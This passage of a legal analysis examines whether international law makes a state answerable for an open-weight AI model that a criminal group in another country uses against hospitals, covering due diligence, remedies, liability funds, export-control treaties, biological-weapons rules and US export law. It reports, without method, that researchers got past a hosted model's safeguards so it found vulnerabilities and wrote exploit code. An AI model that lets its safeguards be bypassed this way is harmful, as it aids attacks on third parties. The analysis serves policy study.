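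A developer cannot withdraw a released model the way the owner of a reservoir can drain it. After a release, the only continued operation that A can regulate is what people in A still do with the model, such as offering the download, publishing tools for it or preparing the next version. A could make the developer take down the official copy and ask State D to have its platform do the same. It could also treat the next version as a major change, for which Article 6 of the Prevention Articles requires a new authorisation.

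Taking down the official copy will not stop a determined group from finding a mirror, and it makes the model harder for defenders to get. It might still deter opportunists who would not look elsewhere, and it would be more effective in the first few hours than after six months. State A cannot excuse a failure to act merely by showing that acting would not have worked. But due diligence requires only reasonable steps, and a careful government could conclude that removing a file with thousands of copies is no longer worthwhile.

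Sharing information is likely to be more useful. The Commission expected states to keep exchanging information after an activity ends if it leaves something dangerous behind, and gave nuclear waste as an example. Unlike waste, which stays in a known place, the copies are in places A does not know, but A can still find out what the model does and tell C which weaknesses the model exploits and what signs an attack would leave. The Prevention Articles require the state of origin to draw up contingency plans in advance and, in an emergency, to notify the states at risk without delay and by the quickest means it has.

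State A may withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. This exception could be large for software, because intelligence agencies keep some weaknesses secret so they can use them. But the Commission called the exception narrow and still expected the state to provide as much information as it could, including a general description of the risk.

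The researcher's discovery does not turn A's original decision into a breach, because the Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer could have known at the time. But A now knows of the danger. If A says nothing and the group attacks C's hospitals a month later, C has a new complaint about A's silence during that month. This complaint resembles *Corfu Channel* much more closely than C's complaint about the release does.

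### How much more care a permanent release requires

In 1997 the International Court of Justice stated, in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case between Hungary and Slovakia, that environmental protection requires vigilance and prevention because of the "often irreversible character of damage to the environment" and the limits of reparation for such damage. The dispute concerned a system of dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build in 1977. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work, citing dangers to the environment, and Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version, which diverted most of the river.

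C will quote this passage, but it does not fit the running case exactly. The Court was concerned with damage that nobody can repair, and an irreversible release does not always cause such damage. Patients' deaths cannot be repaired, but if the attack had only locked the hospitals' billing records for a week, C could have repaired the damage even though the copies were permanent. C's best reply is that a permanent release can keep causing repairable harm, since restoring one hospital's records does not prevent an attack on the next.

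The Court also rejected the Hungarian argument closest to C's, that the ecological danger entitled Hungary to end the treaty. It said there were other ways to deal with a danger that was still vague. C would therefore have to show that the danger is definite as well as permanent.

Other authorities support stricter care where harm would be irreversible. Sulyok cites the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which called for a stringent standard where states' conduct creates a high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the environment. The Commission thought prevention could require measures "by way of abundant caution", even without full scientific certainty. It drew on the Rio Declaration's precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

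In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they contend is now a general principle of international law covering any threat to humanity's existence, and on the human right to life, which they say requires governments to take active steps against threats to life. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

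The argument depends on the scale of the danger. If the possible loss is the whole of humanity, even a small probability may justify action. An attack on hospitals is grave but limited, so C could not reach the same conclusion without further argument. A state harmed by a pathogen that someone made with a model's help would have a stronger case. The legal premise is also open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle.

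C would also have difficulty relying on the right to life, because human rights treaties mainly require a state to protect people within its own territory or jurisdiction, and the patients were in C. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must also regulate companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life abroad. The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in 2024, when it refused to let young people in Portugal bring a climate case against 32 other countries. Even under the Committee's broader view, A would argue that the harm was not direct because it depended on a criminal gang.

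Precaution can also support releasing a model. If A withholds one that would have helped hospitals find and repair their own weaknesses, patients may die because of that too. The principle allows a government to act on incomplete evidence, but it does not determine which action to take. It supports a few weeks of testing much better than a permanent ban, because a short delay does little harm and testing might reveal serious risks.

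### Whether the argument from permanence proves too much

One could object that every publication is permanent. Nobody can take back a published chemistry textbook or a paper that describes a weakness in hospital software, and no general rule of international law requires governments to license such works. If permanence alone were enough to require special care, governments would have to supervise most of science.

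A is right about permanence alone, as a calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that nobody noticed. If it does, it will cause ten attacks a month beyond those that other available models would have made possible, until better defences make it harmless 12 months after the release. Someone discovers the ability one month after the release. If the developer can then withdraw the model, the expected number of extra attacks is 0.1 × 10 × 1, or 1. If it cannot, the number is 0.1 × 10 × 12, or 12.

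In general, permanence adds p × h × (M − T) expected attacks, where p is the chance of a hidden danger, h is the number of extra attacks a month, M is how many months the danger lasts, and T is how many months pass before someone discovers it. For a typical textbook, p or h is close to zero, so permanence adds almost no attacks. For a model, C has to prove the risk before it can argue that permanence makes it worse. Permanence also adds few attacks if defences improve quickly or equivalent models soon appear, since either would shorten M.

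C might add that a textbook needs a reader who can understand and apply it, while a model can carry out many of the steps itself. The attack code that security researchers routinely publish can do that too, but it usually exploits one weakness, so it stops working once that weakness is fixed. C's better argument is that a capable model may also be able to find the next weakness. To support this, C would need test results showing that the particular model can do so.

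### Remedies once the weights are out

A state that has breached international law must stop the breach if it is continuing. It must also make full reparation through restitution, compensation and satisfaction (such as an acknowledgement of the wrong). In the *Chorzów Factory* case of the 1920s, about a factory Poland had taken over, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act".

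A court could order A to end its failure by adopting a proper system for reviewing releases. That would help with the next model but would not affect copies of this one. Restitution would mean restoring the situation before the release, which is impossible, and the State Responsibility Articles do not require a state to do the impossible. C would be left with a declaration that A was in breach and a claim for money, for which it would have to prove causation. It could also ask A for practical help, such as sharing its test results and providing staff to repair the hospitals' systems.

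Compensation might not cover all the damage that followed the attack. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court considered a principle under which an injured state cannot recover for damage that it could have avoided. If the hospitals had working backups but took a month to use them, A could refuse to pay for the damage from most of that month.

An order before the upload would be worth much more to C. The International Court of Justice can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to the rights in dispute, and the permanence of a release would help C meet that test. The Court can also act quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, in Arizona, and the Court made the order the next day. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding.

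C would still need a plausible legal right, enough warning and A's consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Kimi K3 launched as a hosted model 11 days before its weights were published, which would have given another state a little time to act. Other states have no time to act before release if a developer announces a model and publishes its weights on the same day.

C could also approach A directly. Article 11 of the Prevention Articles lets a state request consultations if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity puts it at risk. During the consultations, the state of origin must, if asked, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. C could therefore delay the release but could not veto it. The Commission required the complaining state to have "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" and to explain its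 grounds in writing. Test results like those for Kimi K3 would help C meet this requirement.

A's own courts are another possibility. Article 15 forbids the state of origin to discriminate in access to its courts based on where the injury might occur. If A's law allowed a hospital in A to seek an injunction against a dangerous release, a hospital in C should be able to seek one too. Article 15 would not create that right if A's law gave it to nobody.

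### Compensation without a breach

A disaster can follow even if A did everything that due diligence required. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), which are not binding, were written for that situation. Under them, each state should ensure that victims abroad receive prompt and adequate compensation for damage from hazardous activities on its territory. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. Where appropriate, the industry should contribute to a common fund, and if the money is still not enough, the state should ensure that more is available.

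The Commission defined the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity at the time of the incident that causes the damage. If the incident is the attack, the operator is the group in B, and C's hospitals would have to claim against criminals whom nobody can find. If the incident is the release, the operator is the developer. The Commission left states free to make someone else liable instead, and explained that liability should fall on the party with the most effective control of the risk or the ability to pay. A could therefore pass a law that makes the developer liable.

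The developer would then probably invoke an exception found in many treaties on liability without fault. It excuses an operator that took all appropriate measures if the damage resulted wholly from a third party's intentional wrong. In the running case, this exception would often defeat the hospitals' claims, though they could answer that a developer that never tested its model for hacking ability did not take all appropriate measures. Like the Prevention Articles, the 2006 principles also cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, so C could model legislation on them but could hardly claim under them directly.

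The treaties on oil spills show how such a system can work. As they stood in 2006, they made a tanker's owner liable for up to about 90 million special drawing rights, a unit of account based on major currencies. An international fund covered further damage, up to a total of 203 million. States have also negotiated liability rules for living modified organisms, which can likewise spread beyond recall.

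In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for comparable arrangements for AI. Tran takes the ideas of liability without fault, pooled funds and shared risk from compensation for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage, but does not design an institution, because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely for now. Tran also describes the legal position of foreign developers as unsettled, using the example of a company in South-East Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an American open model, gives patients false information. Those patients could at least sue the company, whereas C's hospitals have only the gang and the developer to pursue.

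A pooled fund could spare the hospitals the hardest parts of their case. They would not have to prove that A was careless and, depending on the fund's rules, might not have to show which model the attackers used or what the attackers would have done without it. Oil importers can contribute to a fund by the tonne, but a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from a download and cannot count the copies other people make. A levy on training costs, or on revenue from a hosted version of the model, would be easier to collect than a charge per copy. Tran also doubts whether governments should use public money to underwrite private risks from a technology whose public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines.

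Governments might review releases less carefully if a fund paid for the consequences. The Commission anticipated this and made clear that the operator's liability does not release the state from its own duty of prevention. C's hospitals could therefore recover their losses from a fund while C asked a court to find that A had breached its duty.

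## Comparison with treaties on sending dangerous things abroad

Several treaties require governments to control dangerous things that leave their territory, including toxic waste, pesticides, modified organisms and weapons. None of them mentions AI models. State C can still argue that they express a wider principle that a state must consider foreseeable harm abroad before it allows something dangerous to leave. State A can answer that states had to write these treaties because no such principle bound them.

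### Pollution, products and publications

The no-harm rule grew out of cases like smelter fumes, which drift across a border without anyone sending them. Pesticides cross because a seller ships them to a buyer, and treaties govern many such shipments. A scientific article reaches other countries because its author publishes it, and governments have no general duty to require a licence for publication.

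An open-weight release spreads like a published article, since the developer offers the model to everyone and does not choose who receives it. But the model is also like a product, because it can carry out much of the work itself. C will therefore stress the similarity to a product, and A the similarity to an article. The comparison with fumes is the weakest of the three, because the weights stay where they are until someone downloads them.

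### Waste and chemicals

The United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* applies when hazardous waste moves from one country to or through another. The exporting state must ensure that the importing state and any transit states receive written notice describing the likely effects on health and the environment. It may not let the shipment start until the importing state has consented in writing and confirmed that the exporter has a contract with whoever will dispose of the waste.

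Even with consent, the exporting state must stop the shipment if it has "reason to believe" that the waste will not be managed in an environmentally sound way. If the disposal contract cannot be carried out and nobody can make other safe arrangements, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back, normally within 90 days. C would quote the phrase "reason to believe" because it requires a government to consider what a recipient abroad will do.

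The Rotterdam Convention regulates, but does not ban, trade in pesticides and industrial chemicals that countries have banned or severely restricted, and in some especially hazardous pesticide mixtures. Once the parties list a chemical, each country states whether it will accept imports, and exporting states must make their companies comply with that decision. A country that refuses a chemical must also refuse it from every other source and stop making it for its own market (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals*, 2014). Under a similar rule for AI, C could not reject A's models while accepting equally dangerous ones from its own companies.

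A state that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home must also notify the importing country before the first export, and again each year. If the importing country doesn't acknowledge the notice within 30 days, the exporting state must send a second one, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). This duty depends on the exporting state's own ban or restriction, so a government that never regulated the chemical has nothing to report. Such a rule would suit AI badly, because it would burden only the governments that restrict dangerous models.

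### Organisms that reproduce

A modified organism is a closer parallel to a file that anyone can copy, because it can multiply after it crosses a border. The Cartagena Protocol (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) applies to living organisms with new combinations of genes produced by modern biotechnology. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the exporting state must notify the importing state or require the exporter to do so. The importing state must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. It has 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent.

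The Protocol has a different procedure for organisms that people will eat, feed to animals or process. A state that approves one for its own market must inform all the other parties within 15 days, through a shared clearing-house, if the organism might be exported. This would suit open weights better, because the notice goes to every country and doesn't depend on there being a known buyer. But the state has to send the notice only after it has made the decision. If a government had approved the release of Kimi K3's weights on the day the hosted version appeared, and had sent its notice on the last permitted day, the notice would have arrived four days after the weights came out.

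Organisms also spread by accident, in which case nobody can be asked for consent. Each party must therefore take measures to prevent unintentional movement across borders, including a requirement for a risk assessment before an organism's first release. If a party learns of a release that is likely to do significant damage in another state, it must notify that state and consult it immediately. C would find these provisions more useful than the rules on shipments, because the main duty applies before the release, even if nobody knows where the organism will go. A would point out that a model, unlike a seed, does not spread or do damage by itself.

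A later agreement, the United Nations' *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2010), covers damage from modified organisms. It requires states to make an "operator" report, evaluate and respond to the damage. If the operator fails to act, the authorities may do the work and recover the cost. An operator is anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and national law can include its developer. The agreement has been in force since 5 March 2018, and a fact sheet from the Convention on Biological Diversity listed 41 parties.

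Naming the developer would help C's hospitals, because nobody can find the gang. But the agreement covers damage from deliberately shipped organisms only if their use was authorised. It probably would not cover the damage if a saboteur used a lawfully imported organism to destroy a rival's fields, and the attack on the hospitals is closer to sabotage than to farming. The agreement also leaves causation to national law and lets states add any exemptions they see fit. It may be the nearest thing to a liability treaty for something that reproduces, but its drafters did not extend it to misuse.

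### Arms and the conduct of the buyer

The Arms Trade Treaty deals with misuse directly. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions (Abramson, *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote*). The treaty covers conventional weapons from battle tanks to rifles, along with ammunition and parts, so it does not apply to a general-purpose AI model.

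*Firing Blanks* (Alley, 2014) summarises the Arms Trade Treaty as prohibiting transfers that would break a UN arms embargo or an agreement on arms trafficking, and transfers with known risks of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Article 6 is narrower on the last point, because it prohibits a transfer only if the exporting state knows that the weapons would be used for such crimes. Where no prohibition applies, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the weapons could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, for terrorism or for organised crime. The state must consider ways to reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an overriding risk remains.

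Of these treaties, this one best protects people in C's position. The buyer of a rifle wants it, so the buyer's consent does not protect the person who may be shot, who may live in a third country. The treaty therefore puts the duty on the exporting state. It also covers deliberate use, which the International Law Commission left out of the Prevention Articles, using the example of a weapons stockpile. C can argue that states have closed that gap for arms, though A can reply that they needed a treaty to do it.

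Nicaragua relied on other treaties when it sued Germany in 2024 for supplying weapons to Israel during the war in Gaza. It accused Germany of failing to prevent violations of the Genocide Convention and humanitarian law, and of helping to commit them. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024* (2024), Nicaragua argued that Germany could not ignore the likelihood that Israel would use the weapons against civilians. Germany replied that it had continuously used all reasonable means to influence Israel.

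The International Court of Justice refused, by 15 votes to one, to order emergency measures over German arms exports to Israel. It took note of Germany's figure that 98% of the licences it had granted since October 2023 were for military equipment other than weapons of war, as the Nicaraguan news site Confidencial reported. But the Court also refused Germany's request to throw out the case, according to ICTJ's *ICJ Rejects Emergency Measures Over German Arms Exports to Israel* (2024). It thought it "particularly important to remind all States" of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to an armed conflict, to avoid the risk that the arms might be used to violate the Genocide and Geneva Conventions.

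The reminder helps C only a little. The Court addressed it to every state and spoke of a risk rather than a certainty, but the obligations came from the conventions and concern arms for parties to a war, whereas the group in State B is a criminal gang in peacetime. The order was also preliminary and did not decide whether Germany had broken the law. And Germany could point to officials who examined applications one at a time, which is not possible once a developer has offered a model to everybody.

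### Malicious cyber tools

States have agreed only on a voluntary norm for hacking tools. In a 2015 report on states' conduct in cyberspace, a group of experts recommended that states seek to prevent the spread of malicious digital tools and techniques. The report is listed in the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025).

The norm fits the running case better than any of the treaties, since it concerns software and does not require a sale or a shipment. But it is voluntary, and the word "malicious" limits what it covers. Most people would not call a model that writes emails and computer programs a malicious tool, even if it can also attack a network. The word fits a version that someone has retrained for break-ins and advertises to criminals. If a developer in State F published such a version and F ignored it, C could therefore use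 the norm more easily against F than against A for the original release.

### Testing the analogy

The table compares the treaties with an open-weight release. It includes Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states from transferring biological weapons to anyone.

| | Identifiable recipient | Border crossing | Consent of the receiving state | Mainly harmful use | Chance to refuse one recipient |
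|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Yes, a contracted disposer | Yes | For each shipment, or up to a year of similar ones | Hazardous in itself | Yes |
| Rotterdam | Yes, at least a country | Yes | A standing answer for each listed chemical | No, but hazardous | Yes, by country |
| Cartagena | Yes, except for accidental spread | Yes | Before the first shipment for release into the environment | No | Yes, except for accidental spread |
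| Arms Trade Treaty | Yes | Yes | Not required from places where the arms may do harm | Made to do harm, with lawful uses | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Not required | Not required | Makes no difference | Yes, by definition | Everyone is refused |
| Open-weight release | No | Yes, at each download | None | No | No, once the weights are out |

The Basel Convention and the Cartagena Protocol define an exporter as someone in the exporting state who arranges the export. A download from abroad moves model weights across a border, but the recipient usually arranges the move. A court could treat the developer's upload as a decision to export to every country at once, which reasonably describes what happened but stretches the definition.

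Requiring consent is also impractical. Suppose a release needed the approval of 190 other states, and each independently approved 98% of models. All 190 would approve a given model only about 2% of the time (0.98 to the power of 190). At least one state would therefore block almost every release, and the Prevention Articles were drafted to avoid giving states such a veto. In the running case, consent would also have come from the wrong country. The gang downloaded the model in B, so an export rule modelled on Basel would have required B's permission to send it there, and B's answer would not have protected C's hospitals.

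The lack of an identifiable recipient seems to help A, because a duty to assess the buyer makes no sense without one. C can reply that A should not escape a duty by letting the developer make it impossible to perform. A government that let a factory leave crates of rifles at the border for anyone to collect could hardly defend itself by saying it never knew who took them.

The developer also has alternatives to giving the model to everyone. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access to AI tools for biology, partly because controlling access makes it possible to oversee how people use them. A developer that kept the riskiest version of a model behind such controls could refuse one user while still serving the rest. This option weakens any claim by A that the only options were to publish everything or withhold everything. It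 does not show that A had to impose managed access on a general-purpose model, which has far more varied uses than a tool for designing proteins.

C's argument looks stronger than it is because its example is rifles, whose purpose everyone knows. The Cartagena Protocol, which covers living modified organisms, shows that states will sometimes regulate a useful product because of an uncertain risk, so a product need not be mainly harmful to be regulated. But the protocol addresses harm that the organisms themselves may cause. Where the danger comes from a criminal's decision, states have mostly limited export-control duties to things with an obvious connection to violence.

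Suppose instead that the developer in A had sold the gang a version built for attacking hospitals, and that A had licensed the sale after reading the contract. That sale would have an identified buyer, a border crossing, a harmful purpose and a chance for A to refuse, so C could compare it with an arms export on almost every point. The actual release shares only the border crossing. If tests before the release had shown that the model was unusually good at attacking hospitals, the release would be somewhat more like an arms export, even though A would still not know who the attackers would be.

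### What the treaties imply about custom

In treaties on goods as different as waste, seed and rifles, governments have accepted that an exporting state must find out about the danger abroad and act on what it learns. The Arms Trade Treaty's principles, in the text held by the International Committee of the Red Cross, refer to all states' responsibility to regulate the arms trade effectively and to prevent weapons from reaching unauthorised users. C would say that a rule so widely repeated probably existed before any of the treaties.

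The treaty makers also seem to have expected general international law to keep applying alongside the treaties. Basel's preamble describes states as liable "in accordance with international law" if they fail in their obligations to protect health and the environment. The secretariat gave the experts preparing Cartagena's liability supplement the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006), which included the State Responsibility Articles and the Prevention Articles. The finished supplement does not affect the general rules on state responsibility. A therefore cannot argue that the treaties replaced custom, but a clause that preserves existing duties does not specify what they are.

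A's inference depends on why states negotiated these treaties. The Rotterdam procedure began as a voluntary scheme. According to FAO, officials at the 1992 Rio summit saw a need for mandatory controls and called for a binding agreement, which opened for signature in 1998. If customary law had already required exporters to respect another country's refusal, it would have been odd to start with a voluntary scheme. Rotterdam also defines export as movement from one party to another, so its export duties do not protect countries outside the treaty. Abramson described the Arms Trade Treaty as the first pact to set common global standards for trade in a wide range of conventional arms.

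Neither inference is conclusive. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the International Law Commission said that a rule's appearance in several treaties may show that it is customary, but does not necessarily do so. A is clearly right about the detailed procedures, since a state has to give another state 270 days to consider a seed, or take back a rejected shipment within 90 days, only if it has agreed to. C's argument is stronger for the general idea of assessing foreseeable harm before allowing an export, which resembles the assessment duty that the Court has already recognised for the environment.

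Each treaty limits even that general idea. States chose what it would apply to, usually in long annexes, and they have not chosen AI models. In August 2025, UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* announced research into whether existing arms control and export frameworks could be adapted to AI, with the malicious use of open models as a case study. In November 2026, Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* still found that policy had not kept pace with the technology. C would do better to establish A's duty from the no-harm cases and then use the treaties as examples of reasonable precautions, rather than as proof of the duty.

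### A release that helps with biological weapons

The case for an existing prohibition is much stronger if the model gives real help with making a pathogen. Suppose the group in B used the model to produce a virus and caused an outbreak in C.

Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bars states from transferring biological agents, toxins or weapons, or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. It also bars them from assisting, encouraging or inducing any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire these items.

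The ban on transfers probably does not cover model weights, because they are not an agent or a toxin, and a general-purpose model is not equipment designed for hostile use. What the model provided is better described as assistance, but the clause on assistance names states and international organisations, and the group in B is neither. The parties have since said at their review conferences that Article III covers recipients below the level of the state and requires effective national export controls. C could use those statements to argue that A had to restrain its private developers too. A would answer that the statements concern transfers and do not extend the clause on assistance to private groups.

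Similar doubts arise for materials much closer to a weapon than software is. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) examines whether the Convention and a related Security Council resolution govern agents made from synthetic DNA or RNA. If they do, according to the paper, the core obligations cover access to that genetic material, as well as its transfer and use. C would need to extend this reasoning from the material to a program that helps someone design or handle it.

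A can also cite Article X of the Convention, which supports the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) recommends treating digital capacity as part of that cooperation. A could argue that releasing a model useful for vaccine research is the kind of sharing the treaty encourages, though Article X does not protect help with weapons.

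Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, was written to address private groups and binds every UN member. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must outlaw such attempts and assistance with them, and must effectively control related materials, including at export. A did not support the group merely by failing to stop a publication, and a developer that knew nothing of the group was not its accomplice. The remaining question is whether A breached its duty to control related materials.

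"Related materials" includes technology that could be used to design or produce these weapons, but only if it is covered by a multilateral treaty or arrangement or appears on a national control list. If A had listed such models and then allowed the release of one without a licence, C would have a good argument that A's controls were not effective. If no list included them, A could say that the duty never arose. The answer therefore depends partly on national export laws, which do not all treat publication the same way. C could object that this rewards a government for leaving a known danger off its list, and the resolution's demand for "appropriate effective" controls gives the objection some support.

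Lists also become outdated. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General warned that AI tools for designing proteins and other molecules may enable people to develop agents that evade export controls. A might reply that anyone using a model to cause an outbreak would still have to get past the controls on physical materials. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that laboratories, trained staff and DNA manufacturers remain barriers but are weakening, partly because some suppliers do not screen their customers and attackers can split an order into fragments.

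No existing treaty clearly forbids a private developer from publishing a general-purpose model that turns out to help with biological weapons. If A's own laboratory published a model knowing that it would help another state's weapons programme, A would probably breach Article III, because A itself would be providing the assistance. An intermediate case is a privately developed tool specialised in dangerous viruses, released when A's officials knew from tests that it would give novices substantial help. C would then have a serious argument under Resolution 1540. It would also have an argument under the no-harm rule, because the damage would be physical and the danger specific.

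C would still have trouble enforcing the Convention. The Convention has no court of its own, and a state that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate. China, the United States and France, which all have companies that publish capable open models, are permanent members with a veto.

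## Whether national export laws treat publication as export

Many countries have laws on what companies may send abroad, which could help either side in the running case. If governments regularly exempt publication from these laws, State A can argue that states see nothing wrong with it. But if A could have used such a law to stop the release, State C can argue that A failed to take a reasonable measure available to it.

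### Items, destinations and licences

Export control starts with a list of items. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, gives each listed item a classification number. The exporter checks that number against the destination to see whether the export needs a licence. The customer and the intended use can also matter, so a product that most foreign buyers can get without a licence may need one if it is going to a military intelligence agency. If a licence is needed, officials approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions.

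The American regulations also treat software and "technology" as items. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use something, so a company can export by sending an email. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Export controls usually exempt published material. The US regulations exclude unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, which can include material posted on a public website (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The European Union also exempts material "in the public domain", as do the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate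 their export controls. A company in one of these countries can therefore normally post a model's weights without an export licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the American export control list for the first time. It created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule broadly excluded models whose weights were public, as Gomes points out. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

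BIS explained at the time that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the moment. C would quote this because it shows that officials had considered the danger and might have decided differently about a more capable model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule.

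### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two hosted versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it to defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

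On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass.

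Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a regulation on exports that might be diverted to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, and the second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using that concern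 to require a licence for every foreigner.

Critics also doubted that using a hosted model is an export, because the user never receives the weights. BIS had treated remote access to cloud software as outside its controls in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

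Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. Rozenshtein raised the possibility that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. That would justify controls on particular answers better than it would justify Lutnick's order, which applied to the models as a whole.

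The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later tested other models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. All eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce Fable's demonstration.

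On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick and asked whether open-weight models with the same or similar abilities remained in public use without restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

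*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page by the company's lawyers, Spencer Fane. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

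### What the order could not have done to published weights

American export law is weakest against the publication of weights, the kind of release that is hardest to control. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter would have arrived three days too late, and the company would have had a good argument that publication had put the weights outside the regulations under § 734.7.

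Rozenshtein considers model weights the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Controlling the weights of a hosted model would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Published weights cross borders, but publication exempts them from the controls.

The law is less clear in the hours before an upload. The weights are not yet public, so Commerce could send an "is informed" letter and argue that posting them on a website open to foreigners would be an unlicensed export. The developer would answer that § 734.7 describes posting as publication, and that requiring a government licence to publish violates the First Amendment. If Commerce won, a licence for named recipients would not help a developer that wanted to give the model to everyone. A contributor to Just Security argued that controls on open models would force developers to identify their users,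 which would end open access but do little about foreign risks.

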